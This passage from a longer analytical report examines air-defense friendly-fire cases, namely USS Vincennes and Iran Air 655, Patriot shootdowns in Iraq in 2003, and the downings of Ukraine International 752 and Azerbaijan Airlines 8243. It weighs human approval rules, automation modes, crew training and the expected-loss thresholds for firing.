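|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode 2, the code of an Iranian F-14 | Mode 3, code 6760, for the whole flight |
| Height | Descending, down to 7,800 feet | Climbing steadily, 12,950 feet at launch |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Route | Veering out of the airway to attack | Inside the airway, about 3.4 miles from its center |

The belief that the aircraft was descending is the hardest error to explain. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have called out falling ranges, which others took for heights, or misread one for the other. Two Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts data to fit what he already believes is happening. The figure of 7,800 feet seems to have entered the crew's memories later. The airliner was at that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit it,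 while it was falling.

These errors reached Washington. Crowe first described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside the air corridor, and President Reagan called the shot "a proper defensive action" in a statement the same day (Reagan Library, 1988). *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, compares Crowe's account with Fogarty's findings.

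### Who approved the shot

The public report does not list the ship's active doctrine statements, because the Pentagon removed the section on them, but the sequence of the shot is clear enough to show that Aegis did not fire by itself. Rogers decided to fire and turned the firing key, and the missile supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order before he pressed the button that authorized the launch. Phalanx did not fire because one of the ship's two mounts was broken and the other, though in automatic mode, was set to "hold fire."

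Rogers's superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded American forces in the Gulf from a ship in Bahrain, also approved the engagement at 10:21 and told Vincennes to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link to check the ship's report and relied on the same mistaken identification, so requiring approval from a higher headquarters added no new information to the decision.

Human authorization was required at two levels, and the crew complied. They reached the wrong conclusion despite correct radar data, which is the reverse of automation bias. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. An automatic rule for sea-skimming missiles, like the sample doctrine statement with its 500-foot height limit, would not have matched an airliner above 12,000 feet.

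The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about which errors mattered. General George Crist, head of the military command responsible for the Gulf, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, and he sent the senior air-defense officer a letter of censure. Crowe doubted that the report was decisive and recommended against the censure, and the Secretary of Defense then ordered it withdrawn. Crowe also argued that without the F-14 label the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight.

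If Crowe was right, the deeper cause was the presumption that a silent aircraft heading for the ship is an enemy until shown otherwise. Weapons tight, which requires a target to be positively identified as hostile, would reverse that presumption. But it might not have saved Flight 655, because Crist regarded the mistaken F-14 entry as a positive identification, and the crew could have believed that it had met the stricter standard too.

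### An air corridor limit and a link to air traffic control

Flight 655 was in Amber 59, an airway 20 miles wide at that point. Vincennes had moved to within a mile of the airway's center. Rogers had seen airliners keep to the center line, so he found it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off, though it was well inside the airway's limits.

A person ordered the Vincennes to fire, so a corridor limit on automatic fire would not have prevented the shot. The rule would have had to bind the crew as well, for instance by forbidding them to fire on any aircraft that was inside an airway, climbing and sending a civil code, unless it had done something hostile. Flight 655 met all three conditions. If Aegis had checked them against its own data and blocked the launch, the airliner would almost certainly have survived. The rule would probably have failed if the crew had relied on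 spoken reports to check them, because the senior air-defense officer had told Rogers that the aircraft had left its route and was diving.

Such a block would also have protected an attacker who flew the same way. Air routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters. Fogarty reported that Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed them and used every IFF mode, including the civil one. Iraqi pilots also followed air routes on their way to attack ships. In the narrow waters near Bandar Abbas, a ship would have had little protection against a careful enemy, who could have satisfied a corridor rule by climbing and setting his transponder.

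Fogarty preferred a height limit and proposed telling Iran that American ships would presume an aircraft harmless only above 25,000 feet, except for small aircraft and helicopters that announced themselves by radio. This limit would not have protected Flight 655, which controllers had cleared to 14,000 feet for its short flight over water, so he also wanted airliners to climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing. Crist rejected the message to Iran, writing that the United States was already handling the matter through the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel.

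A link to civil air traffic control had a better chance of working, because it could have told the crew which flight they were tracking. Controllers at Bandar Abbas had given Flight 655 the code 6760 and cleared it to Dubai on Amber 59. Vincennes could read that code. With a list matching codes to flights, or a controller to ask, the crew could have identified the aircraft within the first three minutes, before anyone called it an F-14.

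Practical obstacles made it hard to identify the flight. The controllers who knew most about it worked for Iran, whose boats were shooting at the ship, so a captain might reasonably have doubted them. The center in Abu Dhabi had neither radar nor radio contact with the flight. American ships had too few civil-band radios to monitor the distress frequency and talk to controllers at the same time. The Navy had first sent its ships airline schedules for the area only five days earlier.

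A lack of coordination had also led to a near miss on 8 June, when the frigate USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai and ordered it to turn, bringing it close to another airliner.

The pilot of Flight 655 was probably not listening to the distress frequency while he climbed and talked to two control centers. Even if he was, Vincennes's warnings identified the aircraft only by position, course, speed or height, so he may not have realized they were meant for him. Only the last civil-band warning, from the frigate USS Sides, used his transponder code, and it came less than a minute before Rogers fired.

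The least disruptive restriction would have been a rule that a second person read the aircraft's height and IFF reply from the screen before the captain fired. Crist noted that a glance at the senior air-defense officer's console would have shown the aircraft climbing. The check would have taken a few seconds. Rogers had that time because the airliner, at 385 knots, needed about 75 seconds to fly from ten miles away to two, the distance within which the Navy thought an F-14 would have to come to drop bombs. Waiting the full 75 seconds would have been dangerous if the aircraft carried Maverick missiles, which reach 13 miles, but a few seconds would have made little difference. The check might not have persuaded Crowe's imagined captain, who fires at any unidentified aircraft, but it would have removed the most alarming report, that the aircraft was descending.

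### How sure a crew should be

The two cases can be put on one scale by comparing what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, meaning that it will attack. If the crew fires and the track is harmless, the loss is L_wrong, so firing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_wrong. If the crew holds its fire and the track attacks, the loss is L_hit, so holding has an expected loss of p × L_hit. Firing is the better choice when holding would lose more, which is when

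p > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_hit).

If only deaths count, and the two possible losses are the 290 people killed on Flight 655 and the 37 killed on Stark, the break-even probability of an attack is 290 / (290 + 37), or about 0.89. A crew following this rule would need to be almost 90 percent sure of an attack before firing at something that might be a full airliner.

The figure is only illustrative, because small changes in the assumptions move it a long way.

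| Assumption | L_wrong | L_hit | Fire only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on Flight 655 and Stark | 290 | 37 | 0.89 |
| The ship can still stop the attack later 70 percent of the time | 290 | 11 | 0.96 |
| A hit kills 300 sailors | 290 | 300 | 0.49 |
| A harmless track is a two-seat fighter on patrol | 2 | 37 | 0.05 |

The last row shows why the F-14 label did so much damage. It raised the crew's estimate of the chance that the aircraft would attack, and it removed the 290 passengers from the deaths that firing was expected to cause. Once Rogers believed the label, a small chance of attack was enough to justify firing by this calculation. If he had allowed a 5 percent chance that the track was an airliner, and had split the rest between an attacking fighter and a harmless one, the chance of attack would have had to exceed 42 percent to justify firing.

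The probability is also harder to estimate than the losses. A threshold of 0.89 means odds of about 8 to 1. To reach it, a captain who initially thinks an attacker and an airliner are equally likely needs evidence that an attacker would be about 8 times as likely as an airliner to produce. If he initially puts the chance of an attacker at 1 in 10, he needs evidence that an attacker would be about 70 times as likely to produce.

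Most of the evidence that Flight 655 was hostile was weak. Any airliner on that route to Dubai would have taken off from the same airfield and flown toward the ship, and a busy civil pilot could easily miss a radio warning. Only the reports of a military transponder code and a descent would have pointed to an attacker, and both were false.

Even a correct identification as an F-14 would not have shown that the aircraft was attacking. In the month before the shooting, American ships challenged aircraft in the Gulf 150 times, and 125 of those challenges were to Iranian military aircraft. According to Fogarty, the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping was in February. The gunfight on 3 July made an attack more likely than on an ordinary day, but nobody could say by how much.

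The rule also ignores everything except deaths, which would have been a serious omission in the case of the Stark. The radar plane had already identified the Iraqi Mirage, so it could not have been an airliner. With one life at stake on the Mirage and 37 on the Stark, the rule would have required the crew to fire at a 3 percent chance of attack. Iraqi pilots had flown the same attack pattern twice that morning without hitting an American ship. If the Navy had applied the rule to every such flight, it would have shot down Iraqi aircraft week after week and soon been at war with Iraq.

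## Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the American-led invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot crews trusted incorrect data, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had misread correct data. Within eleven days, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft.

Patriot's job in the war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its use was therefore restricted by type of target from the start. This restriction did not protect the Tornado or the F/A-18, because in both cases Patriot fired at what it had classified as a missile.

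| | Tornado, 23 March | F-16, about 25 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| False classification | Anti-radiation missile | Hostile, type not public | Ballistic missile |
| Mode | Probably semi-automatic | Automatic, according to a press report | Automatic against ballistic missiles |
| Who approved the shot | The battery crew | Patriot did not fire | Nobody knowingly |
| IFF | No reply from the aircraft | Not public | Not public |
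| Links to other units | Radio relay through another battery | Not public | In contact with its battalion |
| Time to decide | About a minute, or under 10 seconds | Not public | Not public |

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which had the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. As the pilot began to descend from about 18,000 feet, a Patriot crew's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew's IFF query went unanswered. They fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

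The system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending toward the base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's IFF set had a fault that its crew did not know about. Ground staff had checked the encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the set answered any query during the mission. The board thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery could query Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though they may have made no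 difference, because a power failure would probably have disabled Mode 1 as well.

The battery also knew little about what other units could see. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radioing a neighboring battery that had voice and data links. McCarthy (2013) writes in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the accident, that this relay was probably too slow for the battery to identify the Tornado once the symbol had appeared. But he adds that the battalion could have used the relay earlier to tell the crew to narrow the missile criteria, which they could have done by hand.

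The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than 10 seconds. Neither explains what interval the figure covers. The minute may run from the first appearance of the symbol, and the 10 seconds from the end of the identification checks. Either is enough time for a person at the console to order a shot, but only the minute leaves time to wait. Waiting might have prevented the engagement, because the board judged that the system would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed.

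Accounts also differ on whether a person approved the shot. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic", but it was describing the whole war and did not give this battery's mode. The British summary states that the crew had to decide whether to engage and launched the missile. Hawley writes that batteries stayed in automatic mode afterward, which implies that they were already in it. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. They do not say which incidents, but the description fits only the Tornado. Patriot did not fire at the F-16, and Hawley writes that the F/A-18 was shot down in automatic mode. The most likely reading is that the computer classified the track by itself and a person then ordered the shot.

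If the crew had to approve the launch, human authorization did not prevent the shootdown. The person approving the shot had little to go on beyond the system's symbol and the lack of an IFF reply. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile would probably have saved the aircraft, because the system would not have shown the crew a missile. Requiring a battery without its own data link to get confirmation from another unit before firing at an anti-radiation missile would probably have saved it too, but would have left the battery exposed to a real one. The RAF's board also found that the planners who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. A route that took them into account might have kept the Tornado out of their way.

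### The F-16

About two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody died. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, July 2003) reported that the Patriot crew had left the system to run automatically while they took cover, and that it misidentified the aircraft as a foe. The article is weak evidence that the system was in automatic mode. It also reported that the Tornado had failed to return through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft, which is hard to reconcile with the RAF board's later finding that the Tornado crew followed the published speed and height procedures.

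If the report is right, it is unclear why an unattended system in automatic mode did not fire at an aircraft it had classified as hostile. Its launchers may have been on standby, a precaution commanders adopted after the Tornado shootdown, but this is a guess.

The incident matters for crises because the Patriot drew fire without launching anything. In *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, Ding (2024) writes that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. A restriction that blocked launches but still let the radar lock on would not have prevented the incident. Keeping an operator at the console might have, if that person had recognized the track as friendly and broken the lock. In a crisis between hostile forces, a pilot who detects such a lock has even more reason to shoot.

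### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by ordering batteries to hold their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode.

Hawley describes how this arrangement failed on 2 April. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the false track to interference between radar signals. The tactical director, who ran the air battle from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that they should prepare to fire. The batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker for the last part of its flight. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile but detected the F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

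Ding gives a compatible account of the false track. When Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. IFF would have been little use against such a track, whether or not the F/A-18's transponder was working, because there was nothing at the reported position to answer a query.

The story of the launchers rests almost entirely on Hawley. He was not in the command post, but the Army asked his team to study the incidents in 2004, and they read the investigators' classified reports and interviewed people who knew the system. The public summary from the Defense Science Board does not mention standby. Hawley also dates the practice inconsistently. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) he wrote that some units put launchers on standby after the incidents, in the plural, whereas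 his 2017 account places the change between the two losses. If the practice began only after 2 April, it cannot explain the loss of the F/A-18. The 2017 account is probably right, because it is much more specific and includes the director's words and the reprimand that the Army's board recommended for him. The Army's later decision to replace standby with a different control also suggests that the practice had caused trouble.

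On this account, the restriction worked until the director lifted it. Whether a battery would fire depended on both the launchers' status and the computer's mode, and he readied the launchers without knowing or remembering which mode the computer was in. In semi-automatic mode, someone would still have had to order a shot after the launchers were ready.

That person might have ordered it anyway, since the display showed a ballistic missile and time was very short. The Army's board thought the director had enough evidence to end the engagement even after launch, which implies that a pause of a few seconds could have saved the aircraft. Hawley considered the board's view hindsight and the reprimand undeserved.

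### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

The most quoted figure about these events is that 18 percent of Patriot engagements were friendly fire. According to Hawley, it is based on eleven engagements by American units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. It excludes the F-16 because Patriot did not launch. Ding includes the F-16 and gets three in twelve, or 25 percent.

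In ten of the eleven engagements, the crews thought they were firing at ballistic missiles, and one of those was a mistake. In the other, they mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. A rule requiring approval from outside the battery for shots at anti-radiation missiles would therefore not have hindered any valid engagement in this war, although nobody could have known that beforehand.

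The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and it judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. None of the nine missiles caused death or damage. They were slower than the Scuds of the 1991 Gulf War and did not break up in flight, which made them easier targets, but crews had to intercept them high up in case they carried chemical warheads. In 1991 a single Scud killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran after a timing error in Patriot's software prevented an interception. In 2003 Patriot probably saved more people than the three it killed, so switching it off would have done more harm than good.

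The 18 percent also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two of them, or one in 20,500. With E mistaken shots and M real missiles engaged,

share of mistaken shots = E / (E + M) = 2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%.

With the same air traffic and ten times as many incoming missiles, 2 percent of Patriot's shots would have been mistakes. With no incoming missiles, all of them would have been, as in a crisis where nobody has yet attacked and aircraft keep flying. To keep mistakes to 1 percent of shots with nine incoming missiles, Patriot would have had to err only once in about 450,000 sorties.

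Two accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. By the usual statistical standard, they are consistent with an average of anywhere from 0.2 to 7 such accidents in a war of this size. The share of shots that are mistaken over many such wars could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 44 percent.

### Doctrine, drills and trust

By 2002 the Army had dropped its early advice against using the automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues found that official instructions made automatic engagement the default because crews facing a ballistic missile had very little time to decide. This explains much about the F/A-18 shootdown, since the batteries were in the prescribed mode, but less about the Tornado shootdown if a person ordered that shot.

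Hawley reports that the Army's board of inquiry criticized Patriot training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment, and concluded that crews with so little training should not be operating such a deadly weapon. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. After 1991 the Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in important positions. According to an Army briefing that Government Executive obtained, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and their skill at keeping track of everything else in the sky had withered. The RAF's board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had practiced on generic threats but not on spotting false alarms.

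Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley writes that the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. He had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble, so he is hardly a neutral judge of whether he was right. However, the Army's investigators and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and operator control.

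Hawley reported in Armed Forces Journal that his team had mainly found that designers had automated functions without enough thought for what that would demand of the crews, and that the crews then showed automation bias. The team traced the crews' shortcomings to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The evidence of automation bias is stronger for the Army's general attitude than for either shot. Bias explains a mistaken shot only if a proper check would have exposed the error. The crew that shot down the Tornado queried its IFF and got no reply, which agreed with the symbol on their screen. A skeptical crew with the same information might well have fired too, unless they had learned how broad the missile criteria were. When the F/A-18 was shot down, nobody decided to trust the computer at the moment of launch, because the director did not know he was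 launching.

The crews' ignorance of how the system worked explains the two losses better than misplaced confidence at the time. Hawley allows for this explanation when he writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its mode. A crew that does not know how the computer identifies missiles has no basis for doubting its classifications.

### Ding's case against procurement

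Ding looks for the cause earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. Patriot's main contractor, Raytheon, followed a "waterfall" process, in which engineers set the requirements, then design, build and test the system in sequence. Soldiers try it only near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this makes accidents more likely because it produces confusing displays, leaves known faults in place, and misses weaknesses that appear when soldiers use the system in ways the engineers did not expect.

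His best evidence concerns the known faults. Testers had found before the war that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had fixed the problem. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that many exercises had exposed the poor performance of Mode 4 IFF without leading to a robust fix. Hawley also told Ding about an early control panel that the Army fielded because it had already spent the money, even though an insect landing on the panel could change the settings.

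Ding contrasts this with two older theories of accidents. One holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose many parts affect one another quickly and in unexpected ways. He grants that this theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown, where ghost tracks were hard to foresee, but argues that it does not fit faults that testers had already found. The other holds that organizations with experienced operators and a strong safety culture can avoid accidents even with dangerous technology. Ding replies that even better crews would have lacked the time and information to overrule Patriot's classifications.

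That reply is weaker for the Tornado than for the F/A-18, because if the Patriot crew had a minute, knowing to wait would probably have been enough. McCarthy's point about the missile criteria also counts against Ding, because the battalion could have had them narrowed in the field without new software. The communications equipment was missing because of a shipping failure, and the dead IFF set was a British fault that no change at Raytheon would have fixed. Procurement explains why the crews had a system that made such errors, but decisions officers made in the weeks before allowed those errors to lead to launches.

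Ding's comparison case, the airlift-planning software that the US Air Force used to evacuate Kabul in 2021, does not settle the matter either. Programmers revised that software within hours of hearing from users, but Ding acknowledges that the evacuation was a single mission with different stakes. Programmers would find it much harder to rewrite a missile battery's rules for identifying targets in the middle of a war.

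### How the Navy ran Aegis

The US Navy gave people a larger role in operating Aegis, a very similar system. Kahn and colleagues compare the two services and find that Navy staffing, doctrine and training favored the operator's judgment over the computer's. Several qualified sailors help identify a track on an Aegis ship, whereas two people in a van ran the engagement in a Patriot battery. The sailors can identify tracks by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode, and they learned from Navy manuals to expect equipment to fail.

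The Navy's approach also failed when the crew of the Vincennes overrode accurate data. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither arrangement removes the risk. The comparison cannot show which is safer, because it rests on a few accidents in different wars and the two services' circumstances differed. A cruiser has its own team to identify aircraft, while the battery that fired on the Tornado relied on a neighboring unit's radio.

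The difference suggests that Rogers needed someone to check his crew's reports against the screen, while the Patriot crew needed information from outside the system to check the screen itself. Requiring a person's approval does not by itself provide either check.

### What the Army changed

By July 2003 the Army's lessons-learned center had recommended that crews operate Patriot manually and that commanders make every effort to avoid batteries working alone, Government Executive reported. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, improving how systems shared the air picture, adopting an operating protocol that gave people more control over major actions, and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. It expected later wars to be harder, with Patriot fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time.

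The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check of every aircraft after takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said the board's recommendations were being carried out.

The most direct change to Patriot was a control called Weapon Safe, which Armed Forces Journal describes as a replacement for putting launchers on standby. Like standby, Weapon Safe prevents automatic fire, but it requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. An order to prepare the launchers should therefore no longer amount to an order to fire. There is no public information on how often crews use it or whether they use it against ballistic missiles.

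The Army also tried moving the decision to fire from the van to a larger team at battalion headquarters, the Fire Coordination Center, which resembles the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. Hawley observed an operational test of this arrangement and of new software meant to correct the problems of 2003. The soldiers had not reached the required standard in training, and friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were "still all-too-frequent". Because the unit was poorly prepared, the test is weak evidence of how the arrangement would work with a good crew, but it does show that new software and a new command post were not enough by themselves.

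Training changed the least. Hawley writes that by 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to engagement decisions, and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications. But the Army had not lengthened training substantially, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes kept appearing in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

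After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, and it still held that authority in 2017. The restriction's effect on missile defense was not tested in 2003, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

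## Two airliners shot down near alerted air defenses, 2020 and 2024

On 8 January 2020, four hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defense crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. On 25 December 2024, Russian air defenses damaged Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 as it approached Grozny, and 38 of the 67 people aboard died when it crashed in Kazakhstan. In both cases, a government had put missile crews on alert while scheduled airliners were still flying nearby. These cases suggest keeping airliners away from the weapons as an alternative to restricting the weapons themselves.

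### Flight 752

Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board published its final report in March 2021, and AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* quotes its main findings. Three months later, Global Affairs Canada published a rival account, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), by a team of Canadian officials who had also used classified intelligence. Neither government was neutral, since Iran's forces had fired the missiles and Canada, which had lost 55 citizens, was seeking reparations. Only Iran has the launcher's recordings and access to its crew.

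Five days before the shootdown, an American drone strike killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general. Iran retaliated at about 2 a.m. on 8 January by firing some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq. Expecting the United States to strike back, it put its air defenses on their highest alert and moved mobile launchers to positions around the capital. One was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and has missiles with a range of 12 to 16 km. It belonged to the Revolutionary Guards, whose aerospace commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, later said that the air-defense network had warned all units several times of incoming cruise missiles, though no American strike came that night.

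Iran's investigators wrote that the crew moved the launcher 100 meters at 4:54 a.m. and did not realign it with north, which left its display off by 105 degrees. Binnie (2020) noted that an earlier Iranian report had given 107 degrees. Flight 752 took off at 6:12 and climbed northwest on a heading of 309 degrees. The 105-degree error made that heading appear as 54 degrees, or northeast, so the operator saw a target flying toward Tehran from the direction of Iraq.

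| Time | Event | Seconds since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 6:13:56 | The operator begins to analyze the track and classes it as a threat | |
| 6:14:19 | He reports it to the Coordination Center, but the message does not arrive | 23 |
| 6:14:39 | He fires the first missile | 20 |
| 6:14:56 | The missile explodes near the aircraft | 17 |
| 6:15:09 | He fires the second missile | 13 |
| 6:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground | 194 |

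Hajizadeh said that the operator had 10 seconds to decide, but by Iran's own timeline he took 43 seconds between starting his analysis and firing. He could have used that time to check the target's height, because a misaligned launcher shows the wrong direction but the right height and speed. Flight 752 was climbing, as departing airliners do, whereas a cruise missile flies low. The Canadian team's experts made this point, though they did not know how precisely this Tor displayed height.

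The same experts thought he could also have stopped the missile at any time in the 17 seconds before it reached the aircraft by cutting off its radar guidance. Instead, he fired a second missile. According to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*, Iran's investigators thought the second missile probably did not affect the aircraft. The Canadian team concluded from video that it had exploded, but could not tell how much damage it did.

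The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian identification sets often transmit on a different frequency band from the one civil transponders answer, so the Tor may have been unable to query the airliner. The Canadian team could not find out whether this launcher had such a set, or whether it was switched on.

Neither government names the firing mode. Since the operator sought approval and then launched each missile himself, the system was almost certainly not in automatic mode.

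### What Canada disputes

The two accounts agree that the launcher was misaligned, the aircraft was misidentified and the launch lacked approval, but they differ on how the misalignment happened and who else was at fault.

| Iran's account | Canada's assessment |
|---|---|
| The 100-meter move caused the misalignment | An error of this size is possible, but such a short move should not normally cause it |
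| The launcher was on standby from the move until 6:07 | Hard to believe at the highest level of alert; it was probably operating |
| The operator tried to reach the Coordination Center | Nothing confirms that he tried |
| Errors by the operator caused the shootdown | His immediate commanders also failed, and so did those who planned the defense |
| The risk to departing airliners was low | The risk assessment was severely flawed |

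The most important dispute is whether the launcher was on standby. Four airliners took off from the same airport on similar paths between 4:54 and Flight 752's departure. If the launcher was operating, each of them would also have appeared to come from Iraq, and the operator's reports should have shown his commanders that his display was wrong. If it was on standby with its radar off, as Iran says, nobody could have noticed the error until five minutes before Flight 752 took off.

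The Canadian team's argument is plausible but indirect. The team had no recording of any exchange about the earlier flights, and inferred from Iran's description of its own procedures that the exchanges took place. Even if Iran is right about standby, the crew could have compared the display with a known landmark or a single airliner's known position before declaring the launcher ready.

### When the approval rule met silence

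Iran already required human authorization from outside the launcher. An operator had to contact the Coordination Center to identify a target and to get the order to fire. World of Aviation quotes a rule, from Iran's July 2020 report, that an operator who cannot make contact and receives no order may not fire. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator who fired broke this rule. If Iran's timeline is right, the rule delayed the shot by 20 seconds.

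The operator could evidently launch without the center's consent. If the launcher had needed an electronic release from the center, the failed link would have prevented the launch that destroyed Flight 752. But that requirement would also disable a launcher whenever its link failed, and an enemy would try to break the link. Heavy traffic can also break it without any enemy action. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought it more likely that the network or the center's staff had been overloaded.

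Overload would be worse in a real attack because requests from many launchers would queue for the same officer. If each request took 15 seconds, the tenth launcher would wait 150 seconds. A cruise missile flying at 250 meters per second covers 37 km in that time, more than twice the Tor's range.

Whether an operator should hold or fire when command does not answer depends on what is likely to be in the sky. Between Iran's attack and Flight 752's departure, 23 airliners landed at or took off from Tehran's international airport, so an operator near that airport should have treated an unidentified track as a probable airliner. By the break-even rule applied to the Vincennes, if a cruise missile that got through would kill 20 people, the operator needed to be 90 percent sure the track was a missile before firing at what might be an airliner carrying 176. The operator of a launcher guarding a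 remote missile site, far from any airway, could reasonably fire by default.

A compromise is to let a crew that has lost contact fire only at tracks that are fast, low and not climbing. Flight 752 would not have met those conditions, if the display showed its height accurately enough. The crew would still have been able to defend itself against most cruise missiles.

### Flight 8243

Flight 8243, an Embraer 190 from Baku, was about to land at Grozny in southern Russia when something struck it twice in quick succession at 05:13 UTC. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025) reports that Kazakhstan's investigators found damage typical of a missile strike. The pilots flew the aircraft across the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau. Twenty-nine people survived.

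Russian officials said that they had closed the airspace around Grozny and that Ukrainian drones were attacking the region that morning. The time of the closure is unclear. Since the aircraft was about to land when it was hit, the closure either came too late to turn it away or failed to for another reason.

The Azerbaijani news agency Report, in *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings*, blames the shootdown on a Pantsir-S, a Russian short-range system with both guns and missiles, and also describes electronic interference with the aircraft. Armies jam satellite navigation to send drones off course, and the jamming also affects airliners. An airliner without satellite navigation is less able to keep to its assigned path and may appear where a missile crew does not expect it.

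The Kremlin first blamed the Azerbaijan Airlines crash on a bird strike, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025). In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin told Azerbaijan's president that Russian missiles, fired at drones, had exploded near the aircraft. Azerbaijan's foreign minister was still asking Moscow for compensation and a legal assessment in February 2026, according to Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026). In April the two governments reached a settlement that included compensation. daryo's *Full Video of AZAL Plane Crash Released*, a brief translated summary, cites a 2026 statement that attributed the crash to an unintentional action by Russia's air defenses. The summary is a weak source for the statement's wording, but the attribution fits what Putin had already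 conceded.

In an interim report in December 2025, Kazakhstan's investigators concluded that parts of a warhead had presumably damaged the aircraft, but they could not establish its origin, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. By March 2026 they had all the expert assessments and were agreeing on conclusions with the other members of the commission, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026). Russia is one of those members. On 1 May, Kazakhstan's transport ministry said the investigation was continuing despite the settlement, according to Report's *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau* (2026). Kazakhstan does not appear to have published a final report by early October 2026.

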